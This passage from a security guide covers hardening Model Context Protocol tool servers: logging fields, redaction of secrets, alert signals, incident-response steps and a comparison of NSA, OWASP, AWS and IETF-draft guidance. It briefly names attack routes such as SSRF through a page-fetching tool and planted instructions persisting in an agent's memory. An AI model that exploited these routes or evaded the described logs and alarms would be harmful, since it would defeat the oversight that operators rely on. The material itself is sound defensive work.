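| Live probing | Shows what a call can reach in a particular installation | Tools it can't log in to; flaws that none of its calls trigger |
| Manual review | Finds faulty ownership rules and tools that do more than they need | Changes made after the review; live settings, unless the reviewer checks them |

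A company can run a scanner and the acceptance tests on every change to its own tools, and save manual review for new tools, new arguments and new permissions. MCPInspect covers only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and misses tools that the code adds in a loop, so the company should compare any scanner's list of tools with its own inventory before relying on a clean result.

Programs used for testing can have security flaws too. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes a flaw that let attackers run code on a tester's machine through MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers. Version 0.14.1 of MCP Inspector fixed it. Testers should run such programs on a machine without valuable credentials.

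### What to log

A useful log lets an investigator reconstruct a call without asking the model what happened. The record below is for a refused call to `fetch_page`.

```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T09:14:03Z",
  "trace_id": "4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736",
  "user": "customer-118",
  "client": "docs-assistant",
  "tool": "fetch_page",
  "tool_version": "1.4.2",
  "credential_id": "none",
  "url_host": "forum.example",
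  "resolved_ip": "10.0.3.50",
  "approved_by": null,
  "decision": "refused",
  "layer": "address_check",
  "result_bytes": 0,
  "duration_ms": 12
}
```

The record should include the resolved IP address because the hostname may point to a different address by the time anyone investigates. For a successful call, it should also include any redirects and a fingerprint of the result.

The trace identifier links this record to others from the same conversation. Because the protocol no longer has sessions, consecutive calls may go to different copies of a server, each with its own log. The July specification describes how to pass a trace identifier in each request. It also deprecates MCP's logging feature and suggests using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for collecting logs and traces, or, for stdio servers, the standard error stream.

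The proxy and firewall should keep their own logs outside the sandbox, where a compromised tool can't alter them. If the proxy records a connection that matches no tool call, some other code in the container may have made it.

### Keeping secrets out of the log

The NSA recommends logging the exact parameters of every call. This helps investigators, but the parameters can contain passwords, customers' messages or access keys embedded in web addresses. Anyone who can read the log could use those keys.

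A safer approach is to list the fields allowed in the ordinary log and leave out the rest. For a web address, the log can keep the host and the length of the remaining text, since an unusually long address may contain stolen data. If investigators need the full arguments, the company can encrypt them in a separate store, restrict who can read it, and delete them after a few weeks.

Hashing a value doesn't always hide it. Anyone can compute the hashes of all 100,000 five-digit invoice numbers in under a second and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret stored elsewhere, prevents this.

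Red Hat advises recording the user or token behind each action. The log should contain an identifier for the token, never the token itself. Secrets can also reach logs through HTTP headers. MCP tools can mark an argument for copying into a header so that proxies can read it, and a proxy may log that header. The MCP specification advises developers not to mark passwords, keys or personal data this way.

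A tester can check these controls by putting a fake password in a call and searching every log for it, including the proxy and tracing system logs. Published configuration examples are also worth searching. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens in 5,659 examples on mcp.so, five of them still valid in July 2025.

### Which signals deserve an alert

If the assistant makes 100,000 calls a day, a rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of them produces 100 false alerts daily, and staff will soon stop reading the alerts. The most useful alerts are for events with almost no innocent explanation.

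| Signal | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A request to the canary outside a test, or to the metadata service from a tool that doesn't need it | SSRF or a compromised tool | Call someone at once |
| The firewall refuses an address that the proxy allowed | The address check has failed | Call someone at once |
| The proxy records a connection with no matching tool call | Other code is running in the container | Call someone at once |
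| One caller tries many internal addresses or other customers' records | Someone is looking for a weakness | Block the caller and investigate |
| A tool's description or schema changes | An update or a takeover | Block the tool until someone reviews it |
| Schema errors rise sharply | An attack, or a fault in the model's software | Investigate the same day |

The canary therefore works as a low-effort alarm if the company leaves it running after the tests. AWS recommends an alarm on the rate of validation failures. With strict decoding, a properly running model should produce very few schema errors, so even a small rise may mean that someone is calling the server directly or that the parser is faulty.

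### After an alert

The response should usually follow this order:

1. **Disable the tool.** If staff revoke its credentials first, an attacker may simply use the tool to get new ones. Staff should save the container and its logs before deleting anything.
2. **Revoke every credential the tool could reach,** including those that the log doesn't mention. On AWS, removing a role from a machine doesn't cancel temporary credentials already issued, so an administrator also has to deny access to credentials issued before the incident.
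3. **Search other services' logs** for use of those credentials, particularly from unfamiliar addresses, and look for changes that would survive the clean-up, such as instructions in an agent's memory.
4. **Look for the same fault elsewhere,** starting with tools that share code or accept the same kind of argument.
5. **Add the attacker's call to the acceptance tests,** fix the fault, and turn the tool back on when the tests pass.

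A gateway can disable one tool without stopping the whole server. The July protocol requires HTTP clients to name the tool in a header, which the gateway can read without opening the message. But a caller could put a permitted tool's name in the header and the disabled tool's name in the message. The protocol defines an error for such mismatches, and the company should test that its server returns that error.

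A server with one reported fault may have similar ones elsewhere, as two popular servers show. In September 2025, a researcher reported that the PostgreSQL part of executeautomation's database server relied on checking how a query began. In April 2026, getcommit.dev reported the same weakness in the server's MySQL part, the flaw that getcommit.dev's scanner had scored at 73. It also reported two new SSRF flaws in mcp-atlassian's handling of icon and attachment addresses, after other researchers had found the one in the request headers. An inventory of which tools accept addresses or write queries makes the search for similar faults much faster.

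### What the published guidance requires

The main documents differ in authority. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has one list for language-model applications, one for agents and one for MCP, the *MCP Top 10*, which is still in beta. The NSA's document is advice. Mohiuddin's draft is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which lists it but has not given it any formal status as a standard.

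| Document | What it requires | What it only recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol specification, July 2026 | Servers validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs | Clients ask before sensitive operations, set time limits and log calls |
| Model Context Protocol security best practices | Servers reject tokens meant for others; clients running on servers take measures against SSRF during login | Clients block private addresses, check redirects and consider an outgoing proxy |
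| Mohiuddin's draft, June 2026 | Servers check the resolved IP address on connecting and after each redirect, and limit file access | Servers restrict outgoing traffic and log calls |
| AWS guidance | Nothing binding | Strict schemas, a second check on the server, gateway rules, size limits and alarms |
| OWASP MCP list | Nothing binding | Attention to risks such as command injection, weak authentication and missing logs |
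| NSA guidance, May 2026 | Nothing binding | Sandboxes, a filtering proxy, detailed logs, an inventory and regular network scans |

The largest gap concerns tools like `fetch_page`. MCP's advice on SSRF covers addresses that a client follows during login. For addresses in a tool's arguments, the specification requires only that servers validate inputs. None of the first nine titles in OWASP's MCP list names SSRF either. Mohiuddin's draft has the most specific rules for a fetching tool, so a developer should follow them even though the draft has no official standing. It is due to expire on 3 December 2026 unless he renews it.

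One of the draft's rules is already out of date. It forbids servers to process a tool call before the opening handshake finishes, but the July specification removed that handshake. A server built to the new version should check the caller's authorization on every request. Operators of older servers should still test whether tools respond before the handshake, because some servers check access only during it.

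The documents also differ on logging. The specification merely recommends it, and only for clients. Mohiuddin recommends it for servers, while the NSA wants logs to include the identities, the parameters and, where feasible, a hash of each result. OWASP's *MCP08:2025* warns that without logs an agent could leak data for weeks before anyone noticed. A tool server can follow the specification without keeping any record of its calls, so a company that buys one should put the log fields it needs in the contract.

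The NSA goes further than the others and recommends signing individual MCP messages and giving them expiry times, to prevent tampering and replay. MCP has no standard way to do this, so the client and server would both need custom code. For most internal tools, encrypted connections and short-lived tokens tied to one server are a more practical start. Signatures are more useful when messages pass through intermediaries that the company doesn't control.
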